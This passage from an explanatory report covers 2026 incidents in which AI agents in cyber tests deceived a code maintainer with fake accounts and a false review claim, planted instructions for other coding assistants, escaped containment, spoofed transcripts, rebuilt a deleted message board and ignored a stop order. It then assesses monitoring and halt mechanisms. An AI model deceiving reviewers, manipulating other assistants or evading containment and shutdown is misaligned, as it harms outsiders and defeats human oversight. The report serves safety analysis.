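AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In the worst attempt, for example, the warning came, without any arrangement by AISI, from a stranger who happened to be looking at the right project in the right week, knew how to test suspicious code safely, and held to his view when two apparent colleagues disagreed with him.

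Practical obstacles also helped prevent attacks, but they may not last. In the simulated scenarios, when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 more often reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. An agent held back only by obstacles becomes more dangerous as it gets better at overcoming them, and cyber skills are improving quickly. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built.

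AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made three changes and was resuming most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, which staff must now justify, and began monitoring tests as they run. It also reassessed its test design, on the principle that containment shouldn't depend on a model keeping within its limits.

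The controls on access would probably have helped the most in July. An agent that can reach only the sites it needs for downloading tools can't write to a maintainer. But these controls make a test less realistic, because a human attacker would have the whole internet, so the test may underestimate what a model can do. Live monitoring allows AISI to keep more of that realism, but a person or an automated system has to recognise a bad action in time to stop it.

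AISI could also give agents clearer instructions about deception and outside targets. Järviniemi's experiment suggests that this would prevent many attacks but would not be safe to rely on.

### Whether vigilance will hold against persuasive agents

Demir wavered and then held firm, but future reviewers may face better arguments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

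The donation result is the more relevant of the two because people gave money and didn't just report a change of opinion. People also accept code changes at someone else's request, often with little time to think. Given this result, it is hard to assume that an agent's messages would sound artificial or clumsy enough to keep a maintainer safe, and Demir himself thought he was arguing with a human.

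But a code reviewer can run code in isolation to see what it does, and harmful code does the same thing however well someone defends it. Debates and fundraising mostly lack this protection. No quick test can establish whether a policy is wise or a charity deserves £20, so a listener has to rely heavily on the arguments. Maintainers also have reasons to distrust a stranger's code that don't apply to a donor giving to a known charity.

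Persuasion can still work by convincing the reviewer that testing is unnecessary. The agent's second account claimed to have reviewed the code independently and found nothing wrong. A busy maintainer who believed that might have skipped the test that would have exposed the lie. The persuasion evidence therefore applies quite well to reviewers who judge a change by the discussion around it, but poorly to those who test every change themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how many maintainers are in each group.

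An agent can also approach many people. In an invented example, if each maintainer has a 95% chance of refusing a harmful change and they decide independently, an agent that approaches 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will accept it (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). In the Reuters report, the security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa warns that agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts.

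Reviewers can use AI too. Demir did, and it is encouraging that a Claude chatbot helped to expose an agent running on another Claude model. But the agent had also planted instructions for other people's coding assistants, so an assistant that reads the attacker's material may not give an independent second opinion. Running the code gave Demir evidence that didn't depend on anyone's honesty or on a model's resistance to manipulation.

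In a direct test, maintainers would review harmful and harmless changes while an AI argued for some of them, and researchers would measure how the AI's arguments affected the share of harmful changes the maintainers caught. Until someone runs such a test, estimates of how long human reviewers will stay vigilant are mostly guesswork.

### Related incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

AI companies reported several similar failures in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cyber tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. They therefore had better grounds for believing that the targets were simulated than Mythos 5 had in the AISI test.

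Anthropic found these cases by searching old records. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them and found no further cases as serious. At a minute per transcript, one person working full time would have needed more than 75 years to read the flagged ones, so final review on this scale depends on models. In this case, the review came months too late to stop the incidents.

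During a test at OpenAI, agents attacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues had argued against fully autonomous agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

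Seven percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Anyone who reviews an agent's work from its record, as participants in the Magentic-UI studies did, assumes the record is genuine. Demir avoided this problem by testing the code itself.

Meta reported that it had mistakenly connected a model to the internet during a test, and that the model then exploited a security flaw at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

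These were all tests, often with safeguards switched off, so they can't show how often agents would attack outsiders in ordinary use. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS are better examples of what an ordinary user may face. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Neither this count nor Cyera's list of damage caused by agents gives a rate, because neither includes the number of successful runs.

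METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved. AISI has agreed to share its transcripts for such a review, but METR does not appear to have published one yet. The detailed accounts of the July incident therefore come mainly from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model, although Reuters checked Demir's story against archived messages and emails.

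### Stopping a run instead of approving each action

OpenAI has since made its agents easier to stop. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Halting is a form of live monitoring. Unlike someone approving actions, a person who orders a halt needs to know only that something is wrong, because the order stops everything. AISI's staff didn't have to work out which of the agent's actions were harmful before they shut down the runs.

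Halting an agent also takes far fewer human decisions than approving each of its actions. The worst sequence in AISI's test lasted about 34.5 hours, according to the timeline that Willison reproduces. If an agent took one action a minute for that long and asked a person to approve each one, that person would have to answer about 2,070 prompts.

The weakness of halting is that the agent keeps acting until the halt takes effect. The delay has three parts:

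**time to notice + time to decide + time to stop**

AISI took more than two days to notice the problem, then up to an hour to decide what to do and stop the agents. A switch that stops agents in 35 seconds would have shortened that hour but not the two days. It would also have been too slow for PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Halting works best against harm that builds up over hours, such as a campaign to win over a maintainer, provided someone notices the campaign.

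OpenAI also stops a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The rule works like a permission prompt, which blocks an action until someone answers. Under ordinary live monitoring, an agent carries on if the person watching it looks away. The rule could still fail if staff see so many false alarms that they start dismissing alerts by reflex.

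A central switch also avoids the problem Yue had when she typed "STOP OPENCLAW" and her agent carried on. The switch stops the job itself, so the model doesn't have to read the order and comply. It may not stop programs that the agent has already started, since stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop them.

A halt also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. When OpenAI deleted the message board its agents were using and revoked their credentials, the agents rebuilt it another way and resumed working together. After AISI stopped its runs, it still had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the people they had contacted. For actions like these, a person or an automated check has to intervene before the agent sends its first message.
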